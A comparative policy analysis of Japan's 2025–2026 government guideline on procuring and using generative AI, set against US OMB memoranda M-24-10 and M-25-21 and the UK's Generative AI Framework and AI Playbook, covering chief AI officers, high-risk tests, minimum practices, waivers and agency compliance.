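# Japan's government guideline on generative AI compared with US and UK public-sector AI rules

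## The first government rules on generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Japan's main rules for how its ministries buy and use it are in guideline DS-920 (the Guideline), whose first edition dates from 27 May 2025 and second from 12 June 2026. The United Kingdom published a comparable document in January 2024 and the United States in March 2024, and both replaced them in 2025. Commentators often describe Japan's approach as softer than the other two and aimed more at promoting AI than restraining it. Whether they are right depends on who is responsible for AI in each government, which uses count as risky, what officials must then do, and what suppliers have to promise.

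### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the rules through memoranda that bind federal agencies. When one commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to switch off non-compliant AI, OMB cited two recent statutes and its older power to set binding policy on government information technology in its published response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). A footnote in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10, states that the text governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Enforcement therefore falls largely to OMB, which declined to promise budget penalties when commenters asked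 it to.

The British documents are guidance. The 2024 framework came from the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office (Whittaker, *Generative AI framework for Government published*). Most of it describes what officials "should" do.

The Digital Agency, which oversees state information systems, wrote Japan's Guideline with two other ministries, and an inter-ministry body, the Executive Committee of the Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会), approved it. The Executive Committee's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) is labelled "Normative" on its cover, as is the 2025 edition. The committee defines a normative document as one that sets out rules to comply with in building and managing government information systems. So the English word "guideline" is a little misleading. For a ministry, the document is closer to an OMB memorandum than to British guidance,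 and any leniency would be in its specific requirements.

### Japan's interim agreement

Before the Guideline, Japanese ministries worked under a short agreement on using "ChatGPT and other generative AI" for official business. The committee adopted it on 8 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and revised it that September. The last version, the Executive Committee's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), mostly changed which body ministries reported to.

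The agreement's rules depended on the kind of contract behind a service and how confidential the information entered into it was. The committee classed ChatGPT, as then sold, with cloud services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. A ministry usually cannot negotiate special security or data handling with such a provider, so officials were not allowed to enter confidential information. They needed permission to use the service for other work. Each ministry had to decide beforehand which tasks were suitable, and an authorised official had to examine each application, including its purpose and intended users. The committee also told ministries to warn staff about "shadow IT", meaning cloud services that employees use without approval.

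Services under an individually negotiated contract had more room. With these a ministry could handle some information at confidentiality level 2, the middle grade of Japan's three-grade scale, if it first met a list of conditions and got clearance from a central team of officials (the AI Strategy Team, in the 2023 version). The ministry had to:

- disclose that the service used generative AI, and settle who was responsible when someone reused its output;
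- restrict the first users to groups such as national or local government staff;
- assess the social impact of the training data, the likely prompts and the outputs;
- log prompts and outputs, and collect feedback from users;
- tell any members of the public who took part that the service was a trial, and get their consent.

The form attached to the Executive Committee's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第２版）（案）* (2023), the draft of the September revision, turned these conditions into yes-or-no boxes, with a space for free comment. A ministry that put no confidential information into a service did not have to report to the centre at all. That is the weak point of the scheme if the worry is harm to citizens. An official could in principle use a chatbot to help decide a benefit claim, and as long as the input was not confidential, no central body would hear of it. (In practice a claimant's file would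 usually be confidential.)

The Digital Agency ran technical trials of generative AI in government work from December 2023, and on 29 May 2024 it published the *Guidebook for Countering Risks of Using Text-Generating AI (α Version)*. The guidebook is for officials bringing such tools into government systems, chiefly those in charge of development. It sorts risks by use case, by project stage and by form of use, such as a tool built into a particular service or a language model that a ministry's own software calls over the web. It does not cover images and sound, the rights problems facing companies that train the models, or dangers to end users such as deepfakes. The "α" marked it as a draft technical report, and in June 2025 the agency announced that it would incorporate its contents into the Guideline.

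### The UK framework of January 2024

The UK government started in June 2023 with *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023), a page of general principles. Seven months later it published the much longer *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024), where HMG stands for His Majesty's Government. The framework was for people planning or building generative AI systems in government and the wider public sector, including those without technical training. In the foreword, David Knott, the government's Chief Technology Officer, called it "necessarily incomplete" because good practice in many areas did not yet exist.

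The UK framework has ten principles. Officials should understand generative AI and its limits; use it lawfully, ethically and responsibly; keep the tools secure; have meaningful human control at the right stage; manage a system through its whole life; choose the right tool for the job; be open and collaborative; involve commercial colleagues from the start; have the necessary skills; and apply these principles alongside their own organisation's policies, with proper assurance. Under the more detailed guidance on human control, for example, a trained person should review outputs. If a public chatbot responds too quickly for that, the team should test it fully before launch, check it regularly and let users report bad answers to a human.

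The framework also lists six uses to avoid. Two concern harm. They are letting generative AI make significant decisions alone, and using it on its own in areas where it could damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, or the environment. The words "alone" and "on its own" leave room for the same uses with a human in the loop. The other four concern work that the technology did badly in early 2024: tasks needing near-instant responses, tasks where accuracy is essential and nobody adds further checks, decisions that require an explanation of every step, and specialist fields with little training data. The government expected these limits to change as products improved.

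The UK government told organisations to document how they review projects and escalate problems, but let them choose the form of oversight, such as a generative AI review board or a board for the particular programme. It has since withdrawn the framework in favour of its AI Playbook of February 2025.

### M-24-10: officers, categories and a deadline

OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace it to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. That advocacy led to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which directly influenced the memo. The memo covers far more technology than the Japanese and British texts. It applies to AI in general, old and new, and OMB ruled that no system is too simple to qualify. It does not apply to AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies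 are exempt from its main risk rules.

OMB gave every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), the official responsible for its AI. Agencies could give the job to an existing official, such as a chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. The larger agencies, those listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, also had 60 days to convene their senior officials in an AI Governance Board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Each board had to meet at least twice a year.

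The risk rules apply to *rights-impacting* and *safety-impacting* AI. AI is rights-impacting when its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity that has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It is safety-impacting when its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The phrase "principal basis" matters because an agency can argue that a tool merely informed a decision that an official made on other grounds.

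To narrow that argument, OMB added an appendix listing fourteen uses that it presumed to affect safety and fourteen that it presumed to affect rights. The safety list included controlling dams, power grids and nuclear reactors, moving vehicles, diagnosing patients and protecting voting infrastructure. The rights list included identifying criminal suspects, reading licence plates, assessing asylum seekers for risk, screening tenants, hiring and firing, and detecting benefit fraud. Most of these uses involved older, predictive AI. The entries most relevant to generative AI were copying a person's likeness or voice without consent, and translating official communications where the replies are legally binding. A CAIO could remove a listed use from its category only with a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

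For AI in either category, agencies had to carry out a set of minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system until they did. Three came before use:

- an impact assessment, covering the purpose, expected benefits, risks and quality of the data;
- a test under realistic conditions;
- a review by someone who had not been directly involved in building the system.

Once a system was running, the agency had to monitor it, have people re-examine its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the operators, decide which actions needed extra human oversight, and describe the system in plain language for the public. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check for significant disparities between demographic groups, consult the communities affected, watch for discrimination, and notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, it had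 to offer human reconsideration and a way to opt out in favour of a human. The agency was not to use the AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks.

OMB could grant an agency a single extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more practices for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to recertify waivers every year and publish a summary of each one where the law allowed. They also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to report only aggregate figures.

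OMB's M-24-10 addressed the risks of relying on AI outputs, whereas Japan's interim agreement focused mainly on officials entering confidential information. OMB expressly excluded the confidentiality of input data, which other federal policies cover.

### How far agencies had got by the end of 2024

Agencies appointed chief AI officers quickly, and at least 57 had one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* counted 1,757 uses in the inventories of 37 agencies in December 2024, up from 710 a year before, though some were still in development and others had already been retired. Agencies marked 227 of the uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, including 145 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. By 23 January 2025, late submissions had raised the totals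 in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, with 351 marked as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both.

Agencies did less well on the minimum practices. In mid-December, two weeks after the deadline, the federal CIO Council reported in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* that 206 sensitive uses had received extensions. That was about nine in ten of the 227 then on the list. Clare Martorana, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, gave a more positive account a month later in *AI in Action* (2025), writing that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of sensitive uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, and that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". Both accounts can be accurate, since a system missing a single practice still needed an extension, but "select cases" is an odd description of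 nine in ten. Just over half of the rights-impacting uses did not yet have a process for appealing or opting out, the safeguard that an affected person would be most likely to notice.

### Too heavy, or too easy to escape

Some comments on OMB's draft of November 2023 already complained about the burden of its requirements. Stanford RegLab (2023), in a letter whose signatories included the law professor Daniel Ho and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, supported the CAIOs and the real-world testing. But the signatories objected to applying one set of minimum practices to any AI in a benefits programme, even software that digitises paper forms. They pointed out that the Postal Service could not deliver people's mail if it let them opt out of the machine reading of digits, a technique that dates from 1965. They also warned against comparing AI with a perfect human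 official, because by their figures people deciding eligibility for food assistance make errors 44% of the time. The Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?* added that burdensome procedures could push agencies back to older and worse technology.

OMB made some concessions. It moved the deadline from August to December 2024, let agencies use their existing appeal procedures, and clarified that negative public feedback did not oblige an agency to shut down a system. It did not adopt the proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* to approve common AI services once for the whole government, as already happens with the security of cloud services. OMB answered that the risk depends on how a service is used. The same summarising tool needs quite different tests for condensing news articles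 and for reviewing veterans' benefits applications. That seems right for the sensitive uses, but it is a weaker argument for the great majority of uses, which fall outside both categories.

Amos Toh, senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, made the opposite complaint about the final text in a 2024 interview with Federal News Network. Toh thought the framework was one of the most robust available but had two large gaps. Agencies could waive requirements, and they could decide that their AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Both judgements are left to a CAIO who works for the agency that wants the system, and Toh expected law enforcement agencies to take advantage of that. Toh thought some duties, above all the impact assessment, should never be waived.

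OMB had heard much of this at the draft stage. It added the annual recertification and the public summaries of waivers, which EPIC welcomed in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, but it did not abolish waivers or give them an expiry date. It also rejected requests to ban particular uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition, arguing that agencies should be free to use AI wherever they can manage its risks. The binding American memo therefore prohibited no use by name, although the non-binding British framework advised against whole classes of use.

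The 2024 record better supports the critics who said the rules were too burdensome, since nearly every sensitive system needed more time. Toh's prediction is harder to judge because OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025, months before the longest extensions would have run out.

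## How the United States and the United Kingdom rewrote their rules in 2025

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo's tone is quite different, with OMB telling agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", cut bureaucratic requirements and favour American AI products. But most of the old requirements remained. Agencies must still have a CAIO, publish a yearly inventory, and apply minimum practices to their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses. They were still working under M-25-21 in October 2026. The UK had replaced its own framework two months before M-25-21 was issued, and changed less of it.

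### Officers and boards

Agencies had 60 days to appoint a CAIO or confirm the one they had. In the larger agencies, the CAIO must be in the Senior Executive Service or at an equivalent grade. In other agencies, the CAIO must be at least grade 14 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. As before, an existing official with significant expertise in AI can take the job.

CAIOs advise the head of the agency, maintain the inventory and oversee compliance. They also set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, track those decisions centrally and arrange independent reviews. They must also promote AI across the agency, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". This makes one of Amos Toh's worries about M-24-10 more pressing, because the official who can excuse a system from the rules is now explicitly required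 to promote AI.

The larger agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board, still led by the deputy secretary and the CAIO. The board must include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, law, privacy and civil rights, among others. OMB no longer requires the board to meet at least twice a year. OMB also chairs a government-wide Chief AI Officer Council, which will expire after five years unless OMB renews it. For individual systems, OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to decide whether to accept the risk.

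### The high-impact test

OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, *high-impact AI*. It defines this as "AI with an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" that have a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect. The effect can be on:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
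- their access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

OMB writes that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that an official signs off each case. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Agencies can therefore still make the old "principal basis" argument, though in practice this exception can be hard to distinguish from human oversight.

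Section 6 of the memo lists fifteen categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical safety: critical infrastructure, traffic control, robots and vehicles, hazardous chemicals, and medical diagnosis and treatment. A long entry on law enforcement includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, facial recognition and monitoring social media. OMB also lists risk assessments of foreign nationals, decisions on benefits and loans, the detection of benefit fraud, hiring and firing federal staff, and limiting the reach of protected speech. Of the two entries in M-24-10 most relevant to generative AI, OMB kept translation and removed copying a person's likeness or voice.

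M-25-21 presumes a listed use to be high-impact only when the AI already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. This makes the presumption weaker than it looks and nearly circular, since an agency would dispute that very point. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a difference that Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also notes. The procedure for exempting a listed use is also lighter than in M-24-10. An official who thinks the use falls outside the definition must notify the CAIO in writing, and the CAIO gives OMB the determination only on request.

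### The minimum practices

For each high-impact use, agencies must do seven things.

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the code or model can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system adds comments, and the official who accepts the risk signs.
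3. Monitor the system for faults and harms, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, with training specific to that system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can adapt an existing appeal process.
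7. Let users and the public give feedback where appropriate, and take it into account.

Much of this comes from M-24-10. Most of what OMB removed was extra protection for individuals and groups. Agencies no longer have to test for significant disparities between demographic groups, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let people opt out in favour of a human. They must still describe in the impact assessment how they would reduce unlawful discrimination. OMB also dropped the test that benefits "meaningfully outweigh" risks, though an agency must stop using AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risk. Removing the general opt-out duty addresses one of the Stanford RegLab letter's complaints about the 2023 draft. It is harder to see what burden OMB avoided by removing the notice, and people cannot easily appeal against the use of AI if they do not know about it.

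Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. After that they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. M-25-21 does not offer one-year extensions like those agencies relied on heavily in 2024.

It does exempt pilots that are limited in scale and duration, if the CAIO certifies them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The grounds for a waiver and the yearly recertification are unchanged. A CAIO cannot delegate the waiver decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

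OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the details of the inventory. Agencies can report twenty everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code. This keeps much ordinary generative AI out of the detailed inventory, although agencies must list any high-impact use individually. They may withhold an entry where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must still publish how many withheld uses have waivers and how many practices they waived. For each high-impact use in full deployment, they answer nine further questions about testing, review, appeals and the other practices.

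### What agencies had done by the deadline

The 2025 inventories list 3,611 AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec put the increase over 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%, because GovExec used the first 2024 count and Brookings used the later, higher one. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

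Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, up from 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses the year before, but the share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85% of those in the old categories were now high-impact. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and upgraded eight. So the new category did not, on its own, exempt large numbers of systems from the rules. However, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk. Agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, before the deadline, so they may have closed some of the gaps since.

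FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around 3 April for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department reported full compliance, with a single high-impact use. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed the independent review as unfinished. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither replied nor posted an update.

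The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) filled in most of its risk information in July, more than three months late. OMB's rule required it to switch off any non-compliant system in April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some odd revisions to the inventory. Immigration and Customs Enforcement returned a licence plate reader to pilot status and deleted its risk entries, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as in development. But DHS also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact and retired a system that scored immigrants on their likelihood of absconding.

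### The way out of the rules

Toh had expected agencies to exploit both waivers and the phrase "principal basis". So far they have used the phrase far more. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. The one it described was at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the department did not class as high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they judged, on examination, not to be.

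Some of these decisions look reasonable. The Energy Department, for example, removed the high-impact label from two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory. Other decisions are more doubtful. According to a January 2026 FedScoop report, DHS argued that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that produces leads for immigration officers, was not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". But those addresses help determine which homes officers visit, though they may not be the legal basis for an arrest. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

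The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, took the opposite view in August 2026, advising agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the review itself justifies the decision. But it added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use of AI. OPM's chief information officer described some agencies as "overly cautious".

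OPM's position is reasonable if the review really is independent. But an official with hundreds of applications may read little beyond the AI's summaries and rankings, and the agency would then have skipped the tests that could reveal faults in that output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part for much the same reason. OPM itself reminded agencies that they may still use a tool labeled high-impact.

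Waivers may become more important. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 allows the department's CAIO to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that the directive provides for no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

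### What the auditors found

The clearest dispute over the high-impact test is at the Small Business Administration (SBA). Its inspector general found in September 2026 that the agency had not convened its governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The SBA had also left a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, because fraud detection is on OMB's list. The SBA accepted all six recommendations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the SBA had published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure,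 GAO Warns* (2026).

The IRS has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. The Treasury's tax inspector general found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the agency's high-impact models, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

GAO has also criticised OMB's guidance for doing too little about privacy. It recommended that OMB specify the known privacy risks and advise agencies on matters such as auditing models and separating sensitive data, ExecutiveGov reported. M-25-21 covers harm to privacy from decisions made with AI but, like M-24-10, does not cover the confidentiality of the data itself. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft.

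### The UK's AI Playbook

The UK Government (2025) published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* on 10 February 2025 as an expanded edition of the Generative AI Framework. It covers all current forms of AI, which brings it closer to the scope of the American memos. It has new sections on user research, business cases, quality assurance, governance and managing risk, and it includes case studies from public bodies. The ten principles are the same as in 2024, except that "generative AI" is broadened to "AI".

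None of the ten principles requires a chief AI officer or sets out a fixed list of high-risk uses. The advice on oversight is much the same as in 2024, and organisations still follow their own policies and structures. Teams should take legal and data protection advice early, including on equality where relevant, and consider possible sources of bias throughout development. Some instructions use the word "must", such as those to make AI services secure and to carry out user research to understand people's needs.

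In the Playbook's principle on human control, the British government tells teams to ensure that people validate "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". Read literally, this goes further than M-25-21, because AI can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. An American agency could decide that a tool for ranking applicants falls outside the high-impact rules, while a British team following the Playbook would still need a person to check each high-risk decision the tool influenced. But the principle does not define "high-risk" or set a deadline for switching off a system that falls short.

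The UK's firmest requirement is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government departments and those arm's-length bodies within its scope. They must publish a record of how they use each algorithmic tool in decision-making. The government encourages other public bodies to do the same. It also wants any automated reply to the public, such as a chatbot's answer, to be labelled as automated.

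Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. The American inventory had more than 2,000 entries that month. It also includes back-office tools and projects still in development, but those differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

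## Japan's guideline: officers, advisory board and high-risk test, 2025 to 2026

Japan's first full rules came out on 27 May 2025, eight weeks after M-25-21, and replaced the interim agreement on ChatGPT. The Digital Agency wrote them with the economy ministry and the internal affairs ministry, according to *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025). They wanted to treat promoting generative AI and managing its risks as a single task.

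In Version 2.0, of June 2026, the Executive Committee describes the rules as guardrails for promoting use. It tells ministries to move quickly on low-risk uses, such as internal administration, and promises to support high-risk projects that could improve government, provided that the ministry deals properly with the risks. It also aims to make Japan's AI industry more competitive. The language is promotional, but no more so than OMB's in M-25-21.

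### What the Guideline covers

The American memos and the British AI Playbook apply to AI in general, whereas the Guideline applies only to generative AI. The first edition covered text generators built on large language models. Version 2.0 covers systems that take in text or speech and produce text, images or speech. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes a conventional statistical model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, but the Guideline does not cover such a model. For such systems, the Executive Committee only recommends that ministries manage the risks with the Guideline and the government's AI guidelines for business in mind.

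The Guideline also exempts systems that handle state secrets, protected economic security information, other secret documents, or sensitive information about national security or public safety and order. M-24-10 had a similar exemption for national security systems, but both American memos cover law enforcement, which has one of the longest entries on OMB's current list. A generative AI tool for analysing criminal suspects would probably be exempt from the Japanese rules.

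### The officers and the Advisory Board

Each ministry must appoint a CAIO. The Executive Committee expects the CAIO to be the ministry's chief digital officer or a deputy, and the same person can hold both posts. Unlike OMB, the Committee does not ask for expertise in AI. The CAIO promotes generative AI within the ministry, tracks its systems from planning to operation, writes rules for staff, organises training and handles risk cases. About once a quarter, the CAIO sends the Advisory Board an overview of the ministry's systems and how people are using them.

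The Board brings together experts in AI, risk management and cybersecurity. The Digital Agency runs its secretariat, with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute. When a project looks high-risk, the ministry must report to the Board on the project's purpose, safeguards and plans for maintaining quality. The ministry normally reports at the planning stage, but must also report later if circumstances change. The Board assesses the project and gives advice, and the CAIO then makes the final decision on the level of risk. The Board can also ask for a report on a project that the ministry considers low-risk. Officials can get quicker help from the Digital Agency's AI consultation desk, which answers questions about borderline cases, technical methods and procurement.

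American and Japanese CAIOs both promote and control AI, but they have different kinds of discretion. An American CAIO can waive minimum practices, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. A Japanese CAIO has no such power and does not need it, because the Guideline has no fixed set of practices that every high-risk project must complete. Officials choose and adjust the measures to suit the project's stage, risk and purpose, so a small trial can skip some of them, and they do not have to publish those choices. The Japanese CAIO does hear from outside experts before deciding, which M-25-21 does not require.

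Although the Guideline is labelled "normative", the secretariat acknowledged at the Board's January 2026 meeting that the document also contains "informative elements", according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026).

### The high-risk test of 2025

The first edition came with a checklist and a flow chart, which sorted projects into those likely and those unlikely to be high-risk. The secretariat's January 2026 paper on revising the Guideline reproduces the chart. It had four questions:

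- Who will use the system: the public, staff of several ministries, or staff of one ministry?
- Could an error have serious effects? The examples included work that affects basic rights, safety, life or property, work in sensitive policy fields, and work that requires a professional qualification or a full explanation.
- Will the system store or learn from personal information or information at confidentiality level 2, merely handle it, or not handle it at all?
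- Will officials judge whether the output is suitable before they use it?

Planners could also answer "undecided", and the chart then put them on the same branch as the riskiest answer.

The secretariat found several faults in the chart. It could rate a project as high-risk because it handled confidential data, even if the ministry had controlled access well. It treated local government staff and companies like the general public, although they might know enough to spot a bad answer. It also distinguished between systems for one ministry and systems for several, which made less sense once all staff followed similar rules and had similar training. But the chart was too lenient when the work was not serious and only one ministry used the system, because the result could then be low-risk even if nobody checked the output. The secretariat thought this unsafe for AI agents, whose effects were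 still hard to predict.

### The three questions of Version 2.0

The secretariat's March 2026 paper set out the new flow, which Version 2.0 adopted:

1. *The kind of work.* If an error could have serious effects, the use is likely to be high-risk, whatever the other answers. Serious effects on a company's business now count as well.
2. *The users.* If the work is not serious but the general public will use the system, the use is still likely to be high-risk. Projects for officials, or for specific outsiders who can judge the output themselves, go on to the last question.
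3. *Judgement of the output.* If people will use the output without judging whether it is suitable, the use is likely to be high-risk. If they will judge it, the use is likely to be low-risk.

The new test is stricter about unchecked output and more lenient about data, shared systems and informed outsiders. Planners can no longer answer "undecided" and now answer according to what they expect. The CAIO also has more freedom. The marked-up changes show that the CAIO previously had to base the final decision on the checklist but now only has to take it into account.

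Removing the question about data was the most contentious change. Okada, a member of the Board, broadly supported the new logic but warned in January that the deletion might worry the public, and suggested keeping an explanation beside the chart. The secretariat agreed to make the connection clearer. In Version 2.0 the Executive Committee added duties to control access, keep logs and stop systems that learn from their inputs from leaking them to other users. These duties address leaks more directly than a risk label would. But a system trained on personal records can now count as low-risk as long as officials check its output, and the Board may never review it individually.

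Another weakness appears in one of the committee's examples, in which a person registers on a government website and generative AI searches for suitable public services and directs the person to the right page. The committee rates this as low-risk because it treats the person as a specific outsider who can judge the output. But registering on a website does not give someone the knowledge of public services needed to do that. A ministry could use the same reasoning to move a public chatbot from high-risk to low-risk by adding a login page.

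### Two cases under three sets of rules

Version 2.0 lists using AI to write and send replies to a ministry's routine emails, with no official checking them, as an example of high-risk use. Under the 2025 chart, this could have been low-risk if only one ministry used the tool and the emails contained no confidential or personal data.

In the United States, the same tool would usually not be high-impact. A reply about office hours, even without human review, is not the principal basis for any decision or action with a significant effect. The tool would be high-impact if it told people they had lost a benefit and the agency acted on its answer. British guidance permits automatic replies, but teams should label them as automated, test the system thoroughly and give users a way to report bad answers.

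If AI drafts a permit refusal and an official reviews it before it goes out, the use is probably still high-risk in Japan, because the first question in the test is only about the kind of work. The Executive Committee gives a similar example, in which an error affects an administrative procedure and forces a company to suspend its business. Refusing a permit for a small street event might not be serious enough to count as high-risk, but it still calls for a clear explanation.

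Whether the use is high-impact under the American rules depends on what the AI did before it drafted the letter. If the official had already decided to refuse and used the AI only to word the letter, the use is probably not high-impact. If the AI assessed the application and the official largely adopted its conclusion, the use is probably high-impact even if the official signed the letter, though an agency might cite OPM's August 2026 advice on hiring to argue otherwise. Under the Playbook, a person should validate the refusal if it counts as a high-risk decision, and a careful review would be enough to do that. A central government department might also have to publish a transparency record.

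Japan's test is therefore wider than the American one in both cases, because it does not depend on how much weight an official gave the AI's output. The American test is wider for older technology. If a conventional scoring model had recommended refusing the permit, the US agency would still have to apply the high-impact test, but the Japanese ministry would not have to consult the Guideline.

The consequences of a high-risk classification are much heavier in the United States, where an agency must complete seven minimum practices for a high-impact use, obtain a waiver, or stop the use. A Japanese ministry must report the project to the Board and consider its advice, and may need extra safeguards, but the Guideline does not set a deadline for shutting down the system or give the Board a veto. In the UK, the consequences depend largely on the organisation's own procedures. Japan's wide test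 therefore places a relatively small burden on ministries, which may be one reason the government could accept it.

### Agents, audits and risk cases

Version 2.0 defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts towards a goal with some degree of autonomy. The Executive Committee has not yet written detailed measures for agents, or for systems that take in images or produce video. But ministries must still include these systems in their reports to the Board, assess whether they are high-risk, and report any risk cases.

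If a system lets staff build their own agents, the officials in charge must either restrict agents that act without anyone judging their output or require staff to report such agents before using them. Otherwise, an employee could create a high-risk use without the CAIO knowing.

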